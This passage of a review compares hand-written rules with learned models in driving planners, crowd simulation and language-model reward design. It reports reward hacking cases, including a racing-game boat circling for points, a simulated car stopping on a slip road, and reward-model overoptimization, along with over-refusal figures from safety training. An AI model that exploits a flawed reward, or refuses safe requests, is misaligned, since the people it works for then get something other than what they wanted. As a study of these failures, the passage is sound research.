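| PDM-Open | Learned predictor, very simple | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| IDM | Hand-specified rule | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-set reward | 42 | 93 | 92 |

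The closed-loop ranking is nearly the reverse of the open-loop one. A program can copy human paths closely and still drive badly, because small errors add up until the car leaves the road.

Dauner and colleagues also found that a car's recent movement stops being a useful cue when the program drives. They gave one version of PDM-Open only the car's current state, and another version its past two seconds as well. The history raised the open-loop score from 69 to 72 but lowered the reactive closed-loop score from 51 to 38. Recent movement is a good guide to what the driver does next in recordings, but in closed loop it consists partly of the program's own mistakes.

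PDM-Closed benefited somewhat from the benchmark's design. Its scoring scale closely resembles the official one, and the simulator's reactive cars use IDM, as PDM-Closed does. *nuPlan-R* (2025) reports that rule-based planners scored lower when more realistic simulated drivers replaced the IDM cars. Their success therefore depended partly on assumptions that hold better in the simulator than in real traffic.

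### When the rules don't cover the situation

Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024), in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, altered nuPlan scenes to create 80 rare situations, such as accident sites, construction zones, jaywalkers and forced lane changes. PDM-Closed's score fell from 92 to 42. PDM-Closed can't change lanes, so it never reached the required lane, and it scored zero at accident sites because it stopped behind the crashed cars. Tuning would not fix this, because the planner's form leaves out the manoeuvre it needs.

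Even so, the best learned planners in the study scored only 25. Both kinds of planner lost most of their points. The rule-based one lost them because it was misspecified, and the learned ones at least partly because they were trained on the ordinary nuPlan data, which didn't cover these new situations.

A person can also rewrite a rule. *RAD-LAD* (2026) presents a newer rule-based planner that can replan its route while driving and significantly outperforms PDM-Closed. *RAD-LAD* also points out that tests of rare situations partly reflect the limits of PDM-Closed's design, so a low score on them doesn't show that written rules in general perform poorly.

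*Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) lists more recent results on both tests. Its table adds CaRL, a planner that Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a reward.

| Planner | How it works | Ordinary scenes, reactive traffic | Rare situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | Written rule | 77.3 | 31.2 |
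| PDM-Closed | Hand-set reward, 15 plans | 92.1 | 41.2 |
| Diffusion Planner | Network that imitates drivers | 82.4 | 24.7 |
| FlowDrive | Network that imitates drivers | 85.4 | 37.0 |
| CaRL | Network trained on a hand-set reward | 90.6 | Not listed |
| GIGAFLOW | Network trained by driving among copies of itself | 93.8 | Not listed |
| FlowDrive* | FlowDrive with written post-processing | 93.0 | 44.1 |
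| Mosaic | Chooses between FlowDrive* and PDM-Closed | 94.2 | 54.1 |

PDM-Closed still beats both pure imitators on both tests, though FlowDrive has come within about four points in rare situations. The learned planners that matched or beat PDM-Closed in ordinary scenes learned by driving in simulation, not by copying recordings. Jaeger and colleagues wrote CaRL's reward themselves, basing it mainly on progress along the route, with deductions for offences and an end to the run after a collision. CaRL's success does not support learned rewards, because the network learned only how to earn the reward it was given.

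Mosaic combines the two approaches. At each step, it uses a hand-written check to reject plans that would cause a collision and a hand-written score to choose the better of those that remain. Each of its two planners caused 25 collisions when used alone, and the combination caused 16. In rare situations, the combination scored ten points more than the better planner, so the two must often fail in different places.

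### Standing cars and swerving cars

The driving tests so far gave every planner perfect information about its surroundings. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) tested planners with imperfect information. Look replaced only the path planner in UniAD, a network that drives from camera images, with each of sixteen textbook planners in turn. Each one used UniAD's own detections of cars and roads, which contain errors. In a simulator with realistic images, nine of the sixteen scored higher than UniAD's learned planner. The best raised the driving score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100, with settings that Look had chosen on other data and not adjusted.

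The gains depended on what the other car did:

| Other car | Gain of the best textbook planner |
|---|---|
| Standing still | +18.8 |
| Oncoming | +17.8 |
| Driving the same way | +10.8 |
| Steering at the planner's car | −1.0 |

A hand-written planner can steer round a parked car because the geometry of obstacles is the same everywhere. It also checks its plan against the predicted path of each moving car. When a car swerved towards it, the planner relied on UniAD's forecasts, which didn't anticipate the turn.

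The gains don't seem to come mainly from unfamiliar locations, however. They were about as large on scenes reconstructed from UniAD's training dataset, nuScenes (+11.9), as on scenes from two other datasets (+12.7 and +10.8). UniAD's planner apparently handled obstacles poorly even on familiar kinds of road.

### Putting a theory inside a learned model

Researchers can combine a theory with a flexible model. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes an open competition to predict how often people choose one gamble over another. Entrants had data on 210 choice problems and had to predict the choices in 60 new ones.

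The winning entry was a machine-learning model whose inputs included the predictions of BEAST, a written theory of choice, and the individual psychological tendencies that BEAST combines. The organisers expressed each model's accuracy as the number of people one would have to observe before their average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the model does. The winner scored 23.7. The best entry without machine learning, a version of BEAST, came second with 22.7, and the difference was not statistically significant. The only entry with no behavioural theory came 16th out of 20, with 15.2.

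The choice of theory mattered enormously. On problems where people got no feedback, Plonsky and colleagues compared several theories by the same measure:

| Theory | Alone | As an input to a random forest |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 15.2 | 16.8 |
| Prospect theory, with random variation | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| Prospect theory, without it | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Priority heuristic | 0.6 | 3.7 |

The priority heuristic is a short written rule, and its predictions were less useful than observing a single person. The random forest improved on every theory's predictions, and it helped the bad theories most because it could learn to correct their errors. But it couldn't turn a bad theory into a good model with 182 training problems. Prospect theory, which transferred well in the study by Andrews and colleagues, was less than half as useful as BEAST here.

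With so few problems, theory might have won only because data were scarce. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) therefore tested the winning combination on two large datasets in *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*. It predicted more accurately than dozens of behavioural models and than neural networks trained on extensive data. It also worked well in experimental settings it hadn't been trained on. This is good evidence that theory can still help when data are plentiful, at least as one input to a learned model.

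### Can enough data remove the advantage?

The main objection to relying on hand-specified models is that their advantage may be temporary. A network trained on enough varied data rarely has to extrapolate, so a formula that extrapolates well has less of an advantage over it.

The repulsion example supports this objection. If the researcher adds a single measurement at 0.5 m and fits a cubic through all four points, the prediction at 0.4 m is 1.335, within 0.01 of the true value. Even a million more measurements at the old distances couldn't achieve this. More hours of video from the same street may therefore do little to improve a pedestrian model that has to work in a packed station.

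In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained networks on about 500,000 hours of driving, nearly 400 times as much as nuPlan contains. Performance improved steadily with computing power, in closed loop as well as open loop, but with diminishing returns. This weakens any claim that imitation can't produce good closed-loop driving, though a trend among networks doesn't show where a rule-based planner would rank on the same test.

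Small further improvements can require much more data. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) estimates that after 8,192 hours of training data, reducing the final displacement error by another 1% would take about 4,000 more hours, and a 3% reduction would take about 29,000.

How a network learns may matter more than the amount of data. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), a network that imitated drivers approached a plateau after about 20,000 scenes. A network trained by reinforcement learning had far fewer collisions on unseen scenes and covered 99% of the distance to its goals.

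Jaeger and colleagues saw large gains from scaling up reinforcement learning. When they increased CaRL's practice in the CARLA driving simulator from 10 million to 300 million steps, and enlarged the training batches to match, its driving score rose from 31 to 64. A rule-based planner scored 73, but it had information about upcoming hazards that no existing sensor system provides. Jaeger and colleagues tested CaRL in the same towns where it had practised, so the result shows the effect of scale only in familiar places.

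*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes networks that trained only on a map of Tartu and performed worse than GIGAFLOW on two other benchmarks. The lack of variety in training may have contributed, but the paper also reports failures, such as ignoring stop signs, that could have other causes.

Neural predictors have done worse than simpler models on the standard pedestrian recordings, but those recordings last less than an hour. The results are therefore a poor guide to what a network could do with thousands of hours from hundreds of places. Hand-specified models may keep an advantage in very dense crowds, because dangerous crushes are rare and nobody can ethically stage one to collect data.

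### Weak rivals on both sides

Researchers on each side often compare their models with weak versions of the other side's. Dauner and colleagues complained in 2023 that most papers on learned planners tested them only against other learned planners. Look found three years later that textbook planners still rarely appeared as baselines. In both cases, written rules won when the omitted comparison was run.

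Defenders of written rules also choose learned models that are easy to beat. UniAD dates from 2023, and a 2026 learned model called WA-JEPA scored 44.9 on the scenarios where Look's best planner scored 41.8. Look chose that planner after seeing the results of all sixteen, which slightly inflates its score, although the second-best scored nearly as high (41.0). Dauner and colleagues used a version of Urban Driver trained only in open loop, which probably put it at a disadvantage when it had to drive.

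A test that sounds neutral can favour one planner. One of Look's planners beat PDM-Closed by 79.3 to 75.2 on a set of "hard" nuPlan scenes, but other researchers had built that set from scenes on which PDM-Closed did poorly.

The choice of collision test can also decide which planner wins. Look scored UniAD's planner and a textbook planner on real recordings with two published collision tests. The stricter test, which uses the car's true outline at every step, gave collision rates of 0.53% for UniAD and 0.14% for the textbook planner. UniAD's own coarser test reversed the order, with 0.28% for UniAD and 0.75% for the textbook planner. Most of the textbook planner's collisions on the coarser test came from two scenes in which its car was stationary and the test misplaced the car's outline.

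## What changes when a reward is optimised and not only used to describe?

Researchers choose the situations in which they test a crowd model. The recordings may come from a new street or a denser crowd, but they only show what pedestrians do. A training reward has to pass a harder test, because it has to be right about any behaviour an optimiser finds. This difference is the main obstacle to applying the crowd results to AI.

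In the error formula from the last section, $Q$ is the mix of situations in the test. This mix is set independently of a crowd model, but it depends on a training reward because training moves behaviour towards situations with high scores, including those that score highly by mistake. If a reward is wrong about one situation in a million, its average error on recordings hardly changes. But if the mistake gives that situation the highest score, a good optimiser may find it and produce little else.

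A model can predict recorded movement accurately and still have serious gaps. Yue and colleagues' hybrid model, for example, predicted almost as well without its repulsive forces. Removing the collision penalty from a robot's training reward would have a larger effect on the robot's behaviour, because the robot learns how to act by optimising that reward.

### A crowd that saves energy by standing still

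One long-standing hypothesis is that people walk in whatever way uses the least energy. Kwiatkowski, Pettré and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning*, examined what happens when simulated people learn to walk by optimising this. They started from a biomechanical formula for the power that a person uses at speed $v$, in watts per kilogram of body weight:

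$$P(v) = 2.23 + 1.26\,v^2$$

Dividing by $v$ gives the energy per metre, which is lowest at $\sqrt{2.23/1.26} \approx 1.33$ m/s.

| Speed (m/s) | Energy per second (J/kg) | Energy per metre (J/kg) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.23 | Never arrives |
| 0.7 | 2.85 | 4.07 |
| 1.33 | 4.46 | 3.35 |
| 2.0 | 7.27 | 3.64 |

People usually walk at about 1.3 m/s, so the formula describes them well. But a person uses the least energy per *second* when standing still. This doesn't matter when the formula only describes pedestrians, because they already have somewhere to go.

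Every training run has a time limit, which Kwiatkowski and colleagues set at 20 seconds. Standing still for that long uses 44.6 J/kg, and walking uses at least 3.35 J/kg per metre, so an agent whose goal is more than 13.3 m away uses less energy by standing still than by walking to it.

Discounting has a similar effect even without a time limit, because most of the energy an agent would use by standing still is spent far in the future and so counts for little. With a discount of 0.99 per tenth of a second, the best speed for a 10 m walk drops to about 0.75 m/s. For a 20 m walk, standing still is best. Agents also get stuck because they move at random at first and rarely arrive, so they learn that moving wastes energy before they learn that arriving saves it.

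Kwiatkowski and colleagues therefore added a guiding term, which pays an agent for each metre of progress towards its goal. It has to pay more than 1.68 points per metre to make walking at 1.33 m/s better than standing still. They recommend 3.35, exactly what a metre costs at the best speed. For an agent heading straight for its goal, the reward per second becomes

$$-2.23 - 1.26\,v^2 + 3.35\,v \;\approx\; -1.26\,(v - 1.33)^2$$

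This is zero at 1.33 m/s and negative at every other speed, so the best speed no longer depends on the discount.

The guiding term resembles the shaping bonuses described earlier, which leave the best policy unchanged if they have the right form. Such a bonus would be useless here, because the best policy under the discounted energy reward can be to stand still. DeepMind (2020) warns that shaping rewards of any other form can change the best policy, which is what the guiding term is meant to do.

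The researchers tested ten rewards in five scenes with 20 to 50 agents each. They gave each crowd a score, where lower is better, by adding the energy it used, including the energy spent speeding up, to an estimate of what agents who hadn't arrived would still need.

| Reward | Circle | Crossing | Corridor | Moving car | Narrow gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy only | 460 | 454 | 451 | 463 | 460 |
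| Energy and guiding term | 67 | 81 | 103 | 108 | 106 |
| Speeding penalty and guiding term | 59 | 88 | 99 | 120 | 130 |
| Speeding penalty first, then energy, both with guiding term | 58 | 66 | 78 | 111 | 95 |

All four rewards also included a bonus for arriving and a penalty for collisions. Even so, agents trained without the guiding term learned to stand still in every scene.

The evaluation metric also needed correcting, because on energy alone a motionless agent scores better than a trained one. It uses about 45 J/kg, while the best-trained agents used 50 J/kg in the circle scene. The penalty for not arriving corrects this, and it accounts for about nine-tenths of those scores near 450.

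Adding this penalty to the reward created new loopholes. One version based each late agent's penalty on an ideal straight walk over the remaining distance. Without the guiding term, agents learned to approach slowly and accept the low penalty at the end. Another version based the penalty on the agent's average speed so far. Its formula needed a minimum speed, because an agent that had walked away from its goal would otherwise have earned a bonus.

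Another solution is to remove the guiding term once agents have learned to walk with it. Agents trained this way stayed efficient with a reward based on energy alone if the researchers switched off discounting.

### Other rewards for simulated crowds

Hand-chosen weights had caused similar trouble a year earlier. *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds* (Kwiatkowski, Kalogeiton and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which 50 agents had to cross each other's paths under different collision penalties. With a penalty of 20 points, most agents stopped moving, and the crowd used less energy than with any smaller penalty tested. Anyone comparing only energy use would have chosen that setting as the best.

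Their reward also added points for progress and deducted points for deviating from 1.33 m/s. They calculated that if the weight on deviation falls below about 0.09, the speed with the highest reward jumps from 1.33 m/s to 2 m/s, the simulator's maximum, because extra speed then adds more points for progress than it loses for deviation.

Successful optimisation can also make agents look less human. Agents given the exact positions of their neighbours learned almost perfectly symmetrical paths through the circle. Agents with cruder vision performed worse but looked more realistic.

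Optimising a hand-set reward worked well in *A comparative evaluation of machine learning methods for robot navigation* (Gaydashenko, Kudenko and Shpilman, 2020), though the comparison included no learned reward. A simulated robot made 1,000 trips through recordings of Grand Central station. Two networks had learned to steer it by trial and error, gaining points for arriving and losing them for delays and collisions. The paper compared them with a route planner that avoided the squares where it predicted pedestrians would be.

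| Method | Collisions, both moving | Collisions, robot standing still | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with simple rule | 143 | 0 | 7.6% |
| Planner with random forest | 67 | 0 | 1.4% |
| Planner with neural predictor | 25 | 0 | 1.4% |
| Trained network | 8 | 183 | 1.6% |
| Trained network, adapted to the station | 3 | 51 | 1.5% |

Gaydashenko and colleagues disregard collisions with a stationary robot because real people would walk round it. That is reasonable, but if all collisions counted, the planner with the neural predictor would perform best. The simulated pedestrians only replayed recordings and couldn't react, so the experiment can't show how much the robot would rely on real pedestrians to avoid collisions.

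### Boats, cars and traffic jams

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known failure of a hand-set reward. An agent was trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game where players earn points by hitting targets along the course. It found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and crashing into other boats. It scored on average 20% higher than human players. Among people who were trying to win the race, the score was probably a fair measure of how well they raced.

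Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined hand-set rewards for self-driving cars from published research. For nine of these rewards, they could compare the score for a drive that ends in a crash halfway to the destination with the score for leaving the car parked. The crash scored higher under seven of the nine.

They also worked out how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. Suppose that parking scores 0, arriving scores $A$ and crashing scores $-C$. Driving is worthwhile as long as the probability of a crash is below

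$$\frac{A}{A + C}$$

With 10 points for arriving and a deduction of 100 for crashing, the highest acceptable crash rate is 9%, or about one trip in eleven. To lower that to one in 100,000 trips, the deduction for crashing would have to be about 100,000 times the reward for arriving. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, the acceptable crash rate was 2,000 times a rough estimate of the rate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds.

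A designer can't simply raise the penalty, because an algorithm that still drives badly may then learn to stay parked, much as the crowd agents did when they lost 20 points for a collision. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it as the driving improves. Eight research teams told them how they had designed their rewards, and all had used trial and error. Such a team knows that its reward works with one algorithm and one length of training, but not what would happen under stronger optimisation.

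CaRL's more recent results, described in the last section, give a better impression of hand-set rewards.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, varied the strength of the optimisation directly. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks, then trained agents with networks of different sizes. Under five of the nine rewards, more capable agents scored lower on the true reward. Under four of those five, behaviour changed abruptly once the agent's network reached a certain size.

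In one task, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The true aim was a short average journey time, but the flawed reward measured average speed. Small networks learned to merge, but larger ones stopped the car permanently on the slip road. Stopping can produce a higher average speed. For example, if 19 cars are travelling at 30 m/s and merging would slow all 20 cars to 27 m/s, the average after merging is 27 m/s. If the joining car never moves, the average is 28.5 m/s.

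Pan and colleagues checked whether these rewards were bad measures from the start. They found that the flawed and true rewards were positively correlated in most cases, both early in training and, more weakly, after it. The motorway task was an exception. So even a strong correlation on ordinary behaviour doesn't show that a reward is safe to optimise.

### Learned rewards fail under optimisation too

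A learned reward could avoid some of these mistakes, since nobody has to think of every term. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found that it can introduce others. They trained a neural reward on comparisons between pairs of short behaviour clips, while an agent practised on that reward and supplied new clips. Then they froze the reward and trained new agents on it from scratch.

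For a simulated running robot, giving the first agent more practice improved its performance but made the new agents perform worse. This is probably because most of the clips then showed good running, so the data contained little information about how to score a beginner's stumbling, and the frozen reward couldn't guide a beginner.

A second experiment, in a grid of two rooms, showed how a learned reward can fail in places its training data barely covers. The first agent mostly stayed in the inner room, so the data included few comparisons from the outer one, and the network gave some squares there very high scores by accident. Some new agents earned almost no true reward. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five separately trained rewards, the accidental high scores shrank and every new agent did at least as well as the first. Averaging does not remove mistakes that all five networks share.

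Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far optimisation can go before it does harm in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model's answers against the smaller models. The gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

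One way to optimise is to generate $n$ answers and keep the one that scores highest. The gold score then follows

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers differ statistically from the original ones. The constant $\alpha$ measures the initial benefit of optimising and $\beta$ how quickly it turns into harm. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.2, the peak would come at $d = 2.5$, which means picking the best of about 1,400 answers. By $d = 5$, the whole gain would be gone. The researchers chose this formula using up to 1,000 answers and found that it still worked for 60,000.

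When an answer is chosen for its high score and the score is imperfect, its true quality will on average be lower than the score. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Over 1,000 answers, the errors average about zero, but the best-scoring answer has an expected score of 4.6, of which 2.3 is quality and 2.3 is error. True quality still rises with the score in this simple case, so Gao and colleagues conclude that the decline they observed must have a further cause, such as errors that don't follow a bell curve.

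Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem. Larger language models did not make it worse, whereas larger agents did in Pan and colleagues' results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same kind of curve fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how much optimisation a given amount of data supports. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since proposed one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the allowed KL divergence, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

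$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, this rule accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation. It implies that the safe amount of optimisation grows slowly with data. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$ and raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. Ten times as much data justifies raising $K$ by about 2.3, and optimising beyond that risks making the answers worse.

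Aouad and colleagues prove that no method of learning from the comparisons can beat this rate, but their proof assumes that the qualities of different answers are unrelated, so that comparing two answers gives no information about a third. A written formula of the right form would break that assumption, because what it captures about one answer also applies to others. Such a formula might therefore beat the rate.

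### When is a reward impossible to hack?

Is there any imperfect reward that designers could optimise without worry? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a precise answer. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected total of the true reward under policy $\pi$, and $J_2(\pi)$ the expected total of the *proxy*, the reward that the designer uses in its place. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

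$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In other words, some change of policy improves the proxy and makes the true result worse.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth 2 points together. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is safe if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because no choice of rooms then has a higher proxy score but a lower true score than another.

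This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, with a probability of 60%, earns 0.6 points on both the true and proxy scales. Always cleaning only the kitchen earns 1 true point but 0 proxy points, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. If the available policies include an *open set*, meaning a policy and every slight variation of it, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score.

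The reason is geometric. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Here $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected number of times that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. Under each reward, a policy's expected return is a linear function of these counts. Unless the two returns increase in exactly the same direction, some small change in the counts raises one and lowers the other, and any open set of policies contains two that differ by such a change. Considering only nearly optimal policies, or only policies with very little randomness, doesn't prevent this, because those sets contain open sets too.

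For any finite list of policies whose coordinates do not all lie on one line, there is an unhackable proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the condition about the line as a small correction. Somebody would still have to find such a proxy.

The same paper extends the impossibility result to simulators. Even with a perfect reward, if a simulator gets the environment's responses wrong, there will usually be some policy change that improves results in simulation but worsens them in reality. For example, a robot trained among simulated pedestrians who always step aside can learn to rely on people moving out of its way.

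Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of hackable is very strict. A proxy counts as hackable even if the loss is tiny or no realistic training process would ever find the bad policy. CaRL's reward is almost certainly hackable in this sense, yet CaRL still learned to drive well. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a more forgiving definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, under which a proxy that correlates with the true reward is hackable only if optimising it fully gives a worse result than a reference policy. The paper proves that its repaired rewards are not hackable under this definition.

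### Readable and unreadable rewards

Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They recommend training a policy on them in a controlled setting, then checking the policy before anyone relies on it. But their theorem doesn't depend on where a reward came from, so the advice applies as much to a formula with two constants as to a network with billions of parameters.

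Short written rewards and neural rewards typically fail in different ways. A short written reward usually fails because it omits something, which an optimiser can then sacrifice without lowering its score. The motorway reward had no term for the stranded driver, and the energy reward had none for making progress. A neural reward can also omit things, but it can also give high scores by accident in situations its training data did not cover, as in the outer room of McKinney and colleagues' grid.

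The crowd results mainly bear on this second fault. A hand-written repulsion law keeps pushing simulated people apart at densities nobody has recorded, and a simple hand-written reward is similarly unlikely to have accidental peaks in unfamiliar situations. But the crowd results are weak evidence that no term is missing from a reward, because the people recorded already avoid each other and head for their destinations, and recordings of such behaviour barely show when a term is missing.

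Learning the weights of a few hand-written features might avoid the accidental peaks without anyone guessing the weights. McKinney and colleagues' running robot would have been a good test, because its true reward was a weighted combination of forward speed and a penalty for effort. They trained only neural network rewards, so their experiments don't show whether two learned weights would have been enough to train a new agent from scratch.

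## How do written rules and neural reward models compare in training language models?

Written checks have largely replaced neural reward models in maths, logic and much of coding, where a program can check whether an answer is right. For open-ended requests, no written reward has yet matched the strongest neural reward models. Most training now combines the two. Direct comparisons are rare, and in the clearest one a short formula beat one neural reward model and lost to another.

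### From comparisons to a score

Developers usually fit a reward model to pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has picked the better one. They assume that the choice follows a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores that the reward model gives to the two answers. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula is the maximum entropy formula for a choice between two paths, so again the data determine only differences between scores, and adding ten points to the score of every answer to a question would not change any prediction.

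Developers then train the language model, or *policy*, to score highly without moving too far from its starting point $\pi_0$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; E_{\pi}[r(x, y)] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer and $\lambda$ the price of moving away. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and rescales. Suppose the reward model overrates one answer by 2 points. With $\lambda = 1$, that makes the answer 7.4 times too likely relative to the others. With $\lambda = 0.25$, it makes it about 3,000 times too likely. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a general version of this result, in which the effect of an imperfect reward grows exponentially as the penalty falls.

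### How much people write down

The score $r$ can come from a program, a neural network or a mixture of the two.

| Reward | What people write | What a network decides |
|---|---|---|
| Exact check | The whole test, such as "the final number is 42" | Nothing |
| Formula | The measured properties and how they combine | Nothing, or the value of a property such as relevance |
| Rubric | A list of criteria, often with weights | Whether the answer meets each one |
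| Attribute scores | The names of qualities, such as correctness and verbosity | How much of each quality the answer has |
| Single neural score | Instructions for the people who compare answers | Everything else |

A rubric reward is only partly written, because a neural network still does the scoring. In *DR Tulu* (2025), which describes a model that writes research reports, each question has its own list of weighted criteria. A second language model, the *judge*, scores the answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on each. People can read the criteria, but they can't inspect the judge's network and read off why it gave a particular score.

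### A formula against two neural reward models

Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, tried to replace a neural reward model with a formula. Their first formula was the number of words in an answer divided by 100, and they trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to maximise it. Every 500 steps, they scored the model's answers to 805 test prompts with StarlingRM-34B, a strong neural reward model that stood in for human judgement.

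StarlingRM's score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell, while the answers kept getting longer. An earlier study found that rewarding length alone worked well, but its training lasted at most 400 steps.

Kim and Seo next multiplied the length by the share of three-word sequences that are distinct. Because an answer has nearly as many three-word sequences as words, the product is roughly the number of distinct sequences divided by 100. Repeating a 300-word answer therefore adds nothing to the reward, but adding 300 new words on another subject still doubles it. To prevent that, they also multiplied the reward by a measure of how relevant the answer is to the question.

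Long answers are also unsuitable for closed questions, such as how many films a series has. For these, the final version scores similarity to a reference answer instead of length and relevance.

The table compares these formulas with two neural reward models, StarlingRM and UltraRM-13B. The first three columns of results come from training on one set of prompts and the last two from training on another. The Vicuna-Bench and AlpacaEval figures are percentages of comparisons won, as judged by GPT-4. GPT-4 also assigns the MT-Bench scores. SuperNI tests ordinary language tasks.

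| Reward | Vicuna-Bench | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval, second set | SuperNI, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0 | 15.9 | 3.9 | 23.2 | 34.9 |
| Length | 67.5 | 16.9 | 3.4 | 24.1 | 7.4 |
| Length without repetition | 71.9 | 20.3 | 3.9 | 41.6 | 13.1 |
| The same, with relevance | 71.9 | 23.2 | 4.0 | 41.5 | 22.6 |
| Final formula | 76.9 | 23.4 | 4.4 | 37.2 | 34.9 |
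| UltraRM-13B | 73.8 | 28.0 | 4.2 | 34.1 | 28.8 |
| StarlingRM-34B | 79.4 | 29.1 | 4.3 | 44.0 | 17.3 |

The final formula beat UltraRM on four of the five measures. StarlingRM won every comparison based on win rates, but training with it halved the score on ordinary tasks, while training with the formula left that score unchanged.

This is impressive for a formula with so few terms, but the formula used extra information and relied partly on neural models. For closed questions, it compares each answer with a reference answer, which the neural reward models didn't receive. Its relevance measure is a neural network, and GPT-4 labelled which questions were closed. Kim and Seo also fitted the formula to a neural reward model, adding terms until StarlingRM's scores on the AlpacaEval prompts rose steadily. They then used the same prompts for one of the final tests.

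The formula is also poor at picking the better of two answers, the task researchers usually use to grade reward models. On RewardBench, a standard test, it chose correctly 59.5% of the time, compared with 70.6% for UltraRM, 85.1% for StarlingRM and 50% for random guessing. Accuracy on a fixed set of examples poorly predicted what happened under optimisation, much as displacement error poorly predicts closed-loop driving performance.

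Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, list several other studies in which simple metrics replaced a reward model with little loss, and some in which noisy or even random rewards did the same. A good result with a simple reward therefore doesn't prove that the reward captures what people want. Kim and Seo's results are better evidence, because the content of their formula clearly mattered. When they assigned the question types at random, the AlpacaEval score fell from 37.2 to 34.8 and the SuperNI score from 34.9 to 28.4.

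### Rules about refusing

A company's policy on unsafe requests is already a list of rules, so it's a natural place to try a written reward. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, did this at OpenAI. They wrote short statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "judges the user", and had a language model estimate the probability that each was true. The total reward was

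$$R = R_{\text{neural}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

where $\phi_i$ is the probability of statement $i$ and $R_{\text{neural}}$ is an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness. There were about 20 features for each type of request. An algorithm fitted the weights $w_i$ to artificial examples in a couple of minutes on a laptop. This is a reward with hand-chosen features and learned weights, like Gonon and Billard's, added to a neural one.

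They compared it with the usual method of asking trained annotators to rate answers and fitting a reward model to the ratings. The first three columns of results come from human evaluation, and the last from unsafe prompts that real users sent to chatbots. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Avoids unsafe content | Answers safe requests | F1 | Avoids unsafe content, real prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
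| Helpfulness only | 93.6 | 98.1 | 95.8 | 69.3 |
| With human safety ratings | 100.0 | 84.7 | 91.7 | 99.8 |
| With written rules | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 | 96.0 |

The F1 score combines the two columns before it. The model trained with written rules had the highest F1, but the model with no safety training also beat the one trained on human ratings. F1 alone is therefore a poor summary, because the model with no safety training produced unsafe content for nearly a third of the prompts in the last column. On those prompts, the model trained with written rules was a few points less safe than the one trained on human ratings, but it refused far fewer safe requests.

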